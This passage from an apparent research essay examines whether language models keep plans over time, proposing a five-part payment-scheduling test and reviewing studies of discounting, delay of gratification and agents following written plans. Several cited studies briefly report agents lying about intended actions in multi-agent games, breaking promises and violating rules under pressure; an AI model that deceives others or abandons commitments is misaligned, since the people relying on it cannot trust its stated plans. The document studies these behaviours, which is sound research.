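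This method needs stronger assumptions. The value of money must not depend on appetite or on which snack the person gets, and the tester has to know how the person values different sums. The first assumption is plausible if the sums are small and paid long after the second choice, because little that happens between the two choices will change what that money is worth to the person. Augenblick and Rabin used the method to measure how much pay people wanted for tedious work. A person with a β of 0.8 would want 25% more pay for the same work if asked on the day than if asked in advance.

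A tester could do the same with a model by asking it, in week zero and again in week four, how much of a payment due next year it would give up to get the option it prefers. The agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 would give up $10 to wait when asked in week zero, but about $33 to avoid waiting when asked in week four.

Revised choices are also more informative when the agent learns nothing in between, which is much easier to arrange with a model than with a person. A tester can't see how hungry someone is, but can control every word a model receives. The remaining variation comes from sampling. If the model answers in one token, its scores are the same in every run until the draw, as Shkolnikov points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). It can't have learned anything in some runs that it didn't learn in others, so waiting in 30% of runs isn't evidence that it valued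 waiting more in those runs. A model that writes out its reasoning first may come up with different considerations in different runs, so the tester should also collect direct answers.

### A test in five parts

The following test is a proposal. Researchers have tried parts of it, but no published study seems to have run all five parts on the same model. In the test, the model manages a user's account with a tool that schedules payments. Each prompt states the date, so the test can simulate four weeks in a few minutes.

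1. The advance question. In fresh sessions dated 1 March, the model chooses whether the user will receive $100 on 29 March or $110 on 5 April. The tester presents the choice as final, because a sophisticated planner that expected to choose again might report what it would end up doing instead of what it prefers. Several hundred runs, half with each option listed first, give p and the retest rate.
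2. The payday question without a plan. In other fresh sessions, dated 29 March, the model chooses between $100 that day and $110 a week later. The prompt doesn't mention any earlier choice. These runs give q.
3. The payday question with the plan in the transcript. Each session opens on 1 March. The tester explains that the model will be free to choose on 29 March, and the model writes down what it plans to do. The session then continues to 29 March, and the model chooses. The tester counts the mismatches in each direction.
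4. A prediction. In fresh sessions dated 1 March, the tester describes the payday choice and asks what the model will do. Half the prompts say that it will have a record of its plan, and half say that it won't.
5. An offer to commit. On 1 March the model can pay a fee to fix the $110, which removes the choice on 29 March. The tester varies the fee, and makes the same offer for the $100 to identify a model that accepts any offer.

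With 400 runs for each question, a ten-point difference between p and q would be at least 2.8 standard errors. The tester should also try several later amounts, because a present-biased agent reverses its choice only when the later amount falls within a certain range.

In part 3 the model has to write down its plan at the time, because its later report of a plan is not evidence that it had one. Shkolnikov describes telling a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". The software always picks the most likely token until the game ends, then samples when the model reveals its number. Different runs can give different numbers, even though the model's state was identical in every run until then.

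### What each kind of agent would do

The table shows the expected results for agents that, when asked in advance, prefer to wait. The first three have the present bias described earlier (β = 0.7). The last has no present bias but picks "wait" only 80% of the time.

| Agent | Advance question | Payday, no plan | Payday, with plan | Prediction | Fee to fix the $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | wait | $100 | plans to wait, takes $100 | wait | nothing |
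| Sophisticated | wait | $100 | plans to take $100, takes it | $100 | up to $7 |
| Resolute | wait | $100 | plans to wait, waits | wait, if it will have its plan | nothing |
| Merely noisy | wait in 80% | wait in 80% | departs equally often in both directions | mostly wait | under $1 |

The first two parts separate the noisy agent from the naive, sophisticated and resolute planners, because only the planners reverse. The three planners give identical answers until the plan is in the transcript, so these parts can't tell them apart. A noisy agent that knew about its slips might pay a little to prevent them. If it discounts by a factor of 0.95 a week, then in week zero it values the $110 about $3.70 more than the $100, so removing a 20% chance of a slip is worth about 70 cents.

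Real models may not fit any of these rows. A model might correctly predict, as a sophisticated planner would, that it will take the $100, yet still plan to wait or refuse a cheap offer to commit.

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without any self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Even when a model saw the exact test items, its predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24, while its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.28. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. A tester should therefore also ask what AI agents in general would do. If the model predicts that AI agents will take the $100 but that it will wait, its apparent naivety may be self-flattery. If it makes the same correct prediction about both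 and plans accordingly, it meets the economic definition of a sophisticated planner, but the test hasn't shown that it knows anything about itself beyond what it knows about AI agents in general.

The offer to commit can't settle the matter alone. Strack and Taubinsky note that people who are unsure about the future may refuse to commit so they can stay flexible, and that others accept by mistake. With a model, the commitment also has to be real. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that agents can't keep because of how they are deployed, such as a promise to act after the agent has stopped running. The payment software should therefore enforce the commitment, and the prompt should say so.

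### Other explanations and how to control for them

Moving from the advance question to the payday question usually changes the wording as well as the timing, and a model may react to the word "now" rather than to the delay. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, the small model Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that it might have immediate needs. No plausible discount rate explains that choice, but a stock phrase about having money today could. To separate the two effects, the tester can name both payments by date in every question, then add "now" or "today" in a separate set of runs. If the reversal appears only with those words, it may be a response to the wording. A model that ignores dates would also show no reversal, so the tester should first check that the model uses them, for example with the rent payment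 described earlier. The tester should also reword the advance question several times, because the change on payday has to be larger than the changes that rewording alone produces.

The two choices may also differ because the model only describes the one in advance but carries out the one on payday. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked models how they would handle pressure to break a rule, then put them under that pressure. All the models promised to follow the rule, but their decisions differed. In the proposed test, the model should therefore use the payment tool in both weeks. A second set of runs can make both choices hypothetical. If a reversal appears in both sets, the difference between talking and acting can't be the cause.

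The transcript may also contain new information by payday. Even a passing remark can matter: *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that one model reacted to contrary advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. The tester can use the same neutral text between the two dates in every run. In some runs, the tester can also ask on 29 March about a new pair of payments, due in four and five weeks. If the model still prefers the later payment, the text in between hasn't made it generally less patient.

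A model update between the two dates could also change the answer. Compressing four weeks into a few minutes makes this unlikely, and repeating the advance question at the end, with the same model identifier, helps detect it. A firm that wants to know what an update changes can follow Kang and colleagues, who gave different models the same persona, memories and rules. They also ran each model twice on the same materials, and counted a difference between models only if it was larger than the variation between those two runs. For the payment test, the firm would ask both versions the advance and payday questions, and have each version act on the other's plans as well as its own.

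The hardest explanation to exclude in part 3 is that the model favors answers that make it look consistent, or tends to continue as it began. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model for the latitude of a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The difference disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model. In an easier task, the researchers replaced the model's correct answers with wrong ones, and it changed those 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying.

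*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published design to parts 2 and 3. It asked 11 models about their intentions and then observed their behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. For giving in to social pressure, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour fell from 0.47 in the same conversation to −0.07 in a separate one. A tester who ran only part 3 could mistake the influence of the earlier statement for a stable preference.

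The tester can add runs that credit the plan to another agent. If the model follows that plan just as often, it is responding to a recommendation in the text, whoever made it. If it follows only its own plans, it could be resolute or could just be making its answers look consistent. The two behave differently when something happens that the plan didn't allow for. For example, if the model is told on 28 March that the payer will be bankrupt before 5 April, a resolute planner takes the $100, because its plan to wait depended on the payment arriving. A model that still waits for the $110 is only repeating its earlier answer.

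## What language models do when a choice has several stages

No published study seems to have asked a language model what it will choose at a later stage of a decision and then put it at that stage with nothing relevant changed in between. Researchers have asked models about money received after different delays, watched them wait for a reward, and compared the plans that agents wrote with what they did next. None of these designs fully tests whether a model keeps its plan, usually because the model didn't state a plan in advance or may have learned something new before it acted.

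### Plans that agents could revise after hearing from others

The closest design comes from research on lying. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately stated its intended action, announced an action to the other players, and made its real choice after reading everyone's announcements. The prompt for the real choice also reminded the agent of its private plan.

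The researchers counted broken announcements, but in the three games with only two actions, their results also show how often agents kept their private plans. An agent kept its plan if it announced the plan and followed the announcement, or if it announced the opposite and went against the announcement. The figures below are the combined shares of these two patterns in groups where all five agents ran on the same model, with 1,000 choices per figure.

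| Plans kept | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 61.5% | 68.4% | 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 53.7% | 64.4% | 90.5% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner pays only a fifth of the cost of their own dish, so before paying for the others' dishes, they gain 8.4 from the expensive dish and 4.6 from the cheap one. A diner who cares only about their own payoff does better with the expensive dish whatever the others announce, so they have no reason to change their plan in response, and the agents almost never changed theirs.

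The other two games do give agents reasons to change their plans. The El Farol bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers, so an agent that planned not to volunteer should reconsider when it reads that nobody else will. In the planning prompt, agents were also asked how they would react to the announcements, but the scoring uses only the action they intended. Some agents that departed from that action in these games may therefore still have been following their full plan.

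The Diner's Dilemma results are good evidence that a model can carry out its own plan a few messages later when it has learned little that matters in between. But the game doesn't tempt an agent to abandon its plan the way payday does, because no payment gets closer and no uncertain prize becomes certain between the plan and the choice.

In a companion study of nine models, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that agents broke a public promise in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers assigned the promises, so this figure doesn't measure how often models keep their own plans.

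Kang and colleagues pressured models to break rules they had promised to follow, and 2.9% to 6.2% of runs ended in a violation despite a strong commitment. The models had committed in general terms before seeing the scenario, so some violations may come from misjudging what the rules required.

### Discounting questions asked at one moment

Most of the evidence about models and delayed rewards comes from questions asked in a single sitting. *Utility Engineering*, a paper by Mazeika and colleagues from early 2025, found that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices between sums of money at different delays, and that such curves fit larger models better. Under hyperbolic discounting,

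value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where a higher k means less patience. Each further day of delay takes off a smaller proportion than the day before. If k is 0.1 per day, the first day of delay reduces a payment's value by 9%, but the thirty-first reduces it by only 2.4%. An agent like this may plan to wait an extra day when both payments are a month off, then refuse to wait when the earlier one arrives.

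*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026) estimated k with the Kirby questionnaire. The questionnaire consists of 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) explains. Someone who finds $11 today as good as $30 in seven days has a k of about 0.25, while someone who finds $54 today as good as $55 in 117 days has a k of about 0.00016. The models in the June study had values below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. When asked to reason first, a model with 4 billion parameters became more present-biased and one with 8 billion became more patient.

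Since the smaller reward is always available today, the questionnaire can't show directly whether moving both payments into the future would change the ranking. Fish and colleagues also offered the sooner payment immediately in every choice. A fitted curve can be used to estimate the missing rankings, but the estimate depends on the shape assumed for the curve. Predicting a broken plan also requires assuming that, when payday comes, the model will choose as it does now when the smaller payment is available "today". Under both assumptions, Halevy's proposition predicts reversals, but nobody has observed one in these studies.

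Even if both assumptions hold, a tester could easily miss the reversal. The table shows which later payments would make a hyperbolic discounter plan to wait but then take the $100 instead.

| k per day | $100 in four weeks, or more in five | $100 in one year, or more in two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $103.07 to $103.50 | $164.60 to $282.50 |
| 0.013 | $106.67 to $109.10 | $182.59 to $574.50 |

With a k of 0.005, the model in the four-week example would break its plan only if the later payment fell within a 43-cent range. On payday it would value the $110 at about $106 and wait for it, as planned. If the fitted curves are roughly right, a tester looking for hyperbolic reversals should use delays of months or years.

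Some models' answers are hard to describe as discounting. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the sooner amount and the delay, again with the sooner payment available today. For most models, including several that reason before answering, the share of patient choices did not consistently rise as the reward for waiting grew and fall as the delay lengthened. A value of k fitted to such answers predicts little about what the model will do on payday.

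*Artificial Finance* (2025) estimated the two parameters of the β-δ model for seven language models. Four had a δ above 1, which would mean that they prefer to receive the same money later. For Gemini, the median β was 1.13, the opposite of a present bias. An agent with that β and a weekly δ of 0.9 would plan to take the $100, but on payday it would value the $110 at almost $112 and wait. This prediction is based on a questionnaire and may only reflect how Gemini handles such questions.

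A model's choices can reveal something about its plans only if the model also uses dates correctly. The June study gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with various deadlines. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the later payment about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. However, the smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

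### Does time consistency follow from expected utility?

STEER, a 2024 benchmark of economic rationality, treats time consistency as a consequence of the axioms of expected utility theory. If that were right, a tester could ask a model about gambles in a single sitting and establish from its answers that it will keep its plans. The inference works for plans that depend on chance, but not for plans that depend on dates.

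In the common ratio tree, an agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between $3,000 and a chance of $4,000. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the value of both options by 25% when it plans, but not once it reaches the choice. The options rank the same way both times, so the agent keeps its plan. Many recent models seem to calculate expected value, and a model that does so should avoid the common ratio reversal.

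With dated payments, the utilities can change over time. The agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 values the $110 more in week zero and the $100 more in week four. Each week it can evaluate gambles by weighting its current values by probability, which satisfies every axiom. It still breaks its plan, because the axioms constrain its rankings within each week but don't require them to stay the same from one week to the next.

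Deriving time consistency requires the further assumption that the ranking of dated payments, and of gambles over them, stays the same as the dates approach. That is very close to assuming the conclusion. A model could answer every question about gambles perfectly and still take the $100 each time, so a benchmark must test time consistency separately to report on it.

### Waiting for a larger reward

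Bogdanov and colleagues gave models a series of choices in a 20-step task modelled on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At any step, an agent could claim one point and end the task, or it could wait until the end for two. They collected 84,540 runs on eight older or smaller models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 (8B). Agents stopped early in 17.6% of all runs, and in 6.2% of all runs they stopped at the first step. Agents that continued past the first step had an average risk of stopping of about 0.7% per step.

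The agents wrote down their reasoning before each choice, so the researchers could sort the reasons given for stopping. Of the agents that stopped, 37% cited an impulse or craving and 34% weighed costs against benefits. Impulse was the most common reason among agents that stopped in the first six steps, at 43%. Among those that stopped in the last six, 16% cited impulse, 42% weighed costs and benefits, and 20% mentioned fatigue.

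These late calculations are odd because the remaining wait was shortest by then. Ordinary discounting can't explain why an agent would wait at first and stop later. The single point is always immediate, and the two points get one step closer each time the agent waits. An agent that preferred to wait with 19 steps to go has at least as much reason to wait with five to go, whether it discounts exponentially or hyperbolically or has a present bias. The $100 example is different because both payments are distant when the agent makes its plan, and only one of them is immediate on payday.

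A better explanation is that many agents were playing assigned roles. The researchers had told some that they were children or elderly people, or that they craved sweets. Of the child characters that stopped, 54% cited impulse, while 64% of the elderly ones weighed costs and benefits.

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran the same kind of task 19,200 times on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the eight models. About 24% of agents stopped early, half of them at the start. At any step, the odds of stopping were 66 times higher for child characters than for adult ones. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings from the prompts, nearly every agent waited to the end. For this model at least, the task mostly measures how well it plays an impatient character.

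Making agents question themselves before each choice raised the odds of stopping by 42%, though Manakina and colleagues had also expected this to help agents wait. In the larger study, agents whose reasoning contained more words like "because" and "however" were slightly more likely to contradict themselves, though fewer than 2% did even in the group with the most such words. Both results suggest that asking a model to deliberate more before each choice may not help it keep a plan.

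Neither study included a question at the start about whether the agent intended to wait, so an agent that stopped at step 12 may have had no plan to break. Adding that question would have made the task a test of whether models keep their plans. Comparing the answers with the later choices would also have shown whether the child characters expected to give in.

### Written plans and what agents did next

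Agents that work on longer tasks often write a plan first. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out in a simple loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. The plan was in the model's context, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had completed all the declared steps in order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

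| Plans carried out in order | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The range was 12–45% on three of the four benchmarks. The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, but Gemma 4's figure on SWE-bench was 12%. The models did better on the fourth benchmark, WebArena.

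Models were less likely to carry out longer plans in full. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 carried out 39% of its plans with four or five steps, 31% of those with six or seven, and 10% of those with eight to ten. An agent with a constant 81% chance of carrying out each step as planned would show a similar decline, to about 39%, 25% and 15%. An agent can therefore score low on whole plans even if it follows its plan at four steps out of five. A constant chance per step doesn't explain every case, though. On ALFWorld, Gemma 4's rate dropped from 50% for plans with four or five steps to 5% for those with six or seven, when a constant chance would have lowered it only to about 36%.

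The researchers ran everything three times with different random seeds, and the rates barely changed. Gemma 4's rate on Mind2Web had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't show that the agent's individual choices were stable. The overall rate would be steady if the same 28% of tasks went to plan every time, but also if every task had a 28% chance of going to plan, because the differences between runs would cancel out over many tasks. In the second case, two runs would give the same result on only 60% of tasks. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the runs task by task.

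Some departures from plans were probably sensible. An agent that plans to look for an apple in the fridge and then the cupboard should drop the second step if it finds the apple in the fridge. One of the four planning styles that the models could choose calls for revising the remaining steps as results come in. The checking program looks for the steps as first written, so it could count an agent that used this style properly as having abandoned its plan. Because agents keep getting new information from the environment, the figures give only an upper limit on how often they broke plans without good reason.

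Oota and colleagues also tried programs that enforce each planning style, so that the agent can't drift out of it. Task success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. Keeping to the plan may not be the whole cause, because the most successful style on ALFWorld also gave the agent more than one try. In that style, called search, the agent carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the best attempt.

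In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) followed agents through games of *Civilization VI*, which can last over 300 turns. The agents kept a planning diary, and the researchers measured the share of concrete commitments the agents carried out within ten turns, counting partly completed ones as half. Scores for the four model families ranged from 48.2% to 65.8%, but only 23 games met the researchers' criteria, so the differences between models mean little. Andrews and colleagues point out that the score can't distinguish poor follow-through from a good change of plan, which a game with active opponents often requires.

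Errors in extracting an agent's plan can make the agent look less consistent than it is. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents that reasoned about a poker hand, stated a decision and then acted. The action seemed to contradict the decision in 22–26% of cases when software extracted the decision from ordinary text, but in only 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner when the agent put its decision in a marked field.

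Wang's agents acted immediately after deciding, so their error rate measures how often they failed to carry out a decision, not whether they keep to a plan over time. The shortfalls in longer tasks are much larger than that error rate, so simple slips are unlikely to explain them. They probably depend more on what the agents read between planning and acting, and on mistakes in matching actions to plans.

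### Removing the record of a plan

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (August 2026), Arjmandi tested what happens when an agent playing interactive puzzle games loses its record of a plan. Ordinary code turned the model's proposals into a plan, stored it outside the model's context, and consulted it when the agent acted. The agent abandoned the plan at none of the scored steps when this store was switched on, and at essentially all of them when it was switched off.

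This apparently large contrast rests on very little data. Arjmandi made three runs per condition on one game, and one of the runs without the store produced no plan to compare with, which leaves two in that condition. Keeping to the plan also didn't help the agent win, as none of the project's 52 runs completed a level.

More importantly, the code worked out which plan the full system would have adopted and scored the agent without the store against it, but never showed the agent that plan. The experiment therefore shows that the agent didn't arrive at the same sequence of actions on its own. It doesn't show dynamic inconsistency, because the agent wasn't abandoning a plan it had made.

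It would also be wrong to call the agent with the store resolute, because code kept the commitment regardless of what the model was attending to, as the ropes keep Ulysses on course. The result fits the point that a language model needs a record to keep a plan across a long task, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a record it could ignore.

A third condition, in which the plan is visible in the prompt but nothing enforces it, would answer that question. Oota and colleagues used this condition, but their agents were also learning about the task as they went. Combining the two designs would help, especially with a task that offers a tempting alternative at a known step and gives the agent no new information before then.

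### Self-predictions, stated preferences and play

If models do break plans, they may fail to predict it. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). Showing a model its own record in similar situations raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at predicting what set them apart from other models.

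A model asked in week zero what it will do on payday must also answer from a description alone. These results therefore suggest that a model with a present bias would plan naively. This is only a guess, because Blandfort and Pawar mostly studied behaviours that models have reason to deny, and a choice between two sums of money may be easier to predict.

A model's stated preferences can also fail to predict its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) compared models' answers on 15 standard tests of preference with their play in three multi-round games, where players had to balance their own payoff against other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict the play. But a description of a model's behaviour fitted to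 one game helped predict its choices in the others, so the play had some regularity that the tests didn't capture.

This mismatch is between two kinds of task and may have nothing to do with time. The researchers didn't ask a model in the first round what it would do in the fifth. A model's choices in these games also depend on what it expects other players to do, so it could hold the same preferences throughout and still play differently from what its test answers suggest.

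Abels and colleagues separate what an agent wants from how it chooses, which is the most useful part of their work for studying plans. In their model, an agent can discount, and it can also sometimes look only one step ahead, repeat its last action out of habit, or pick at random. Any of these can make an agent depart from a plan, and looking only one step ahead can produce behavior that closely resembles present bias.

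A tester might conclude that an agent has a present bias when it doesn't discount at all but looks only one step ahead in 60% of its decisions. In week zero neither option pays anything immediately, so in those cases the agent picks at random, and it waits in 70% of runs overall. On payday, looking one step ahead means comparing $100 with nothing, so it waits in only 40% of runs, and the tester sees a reversal. Raising the later payment to $1,000 would help to distinguish present bias from short-sightedness. The agent with β = 0.7 would then wait every time, while the short-sighted one would still take the $100 in 60% of runs, because in those runs it doesn't look far enough ahead to count the $1,000.
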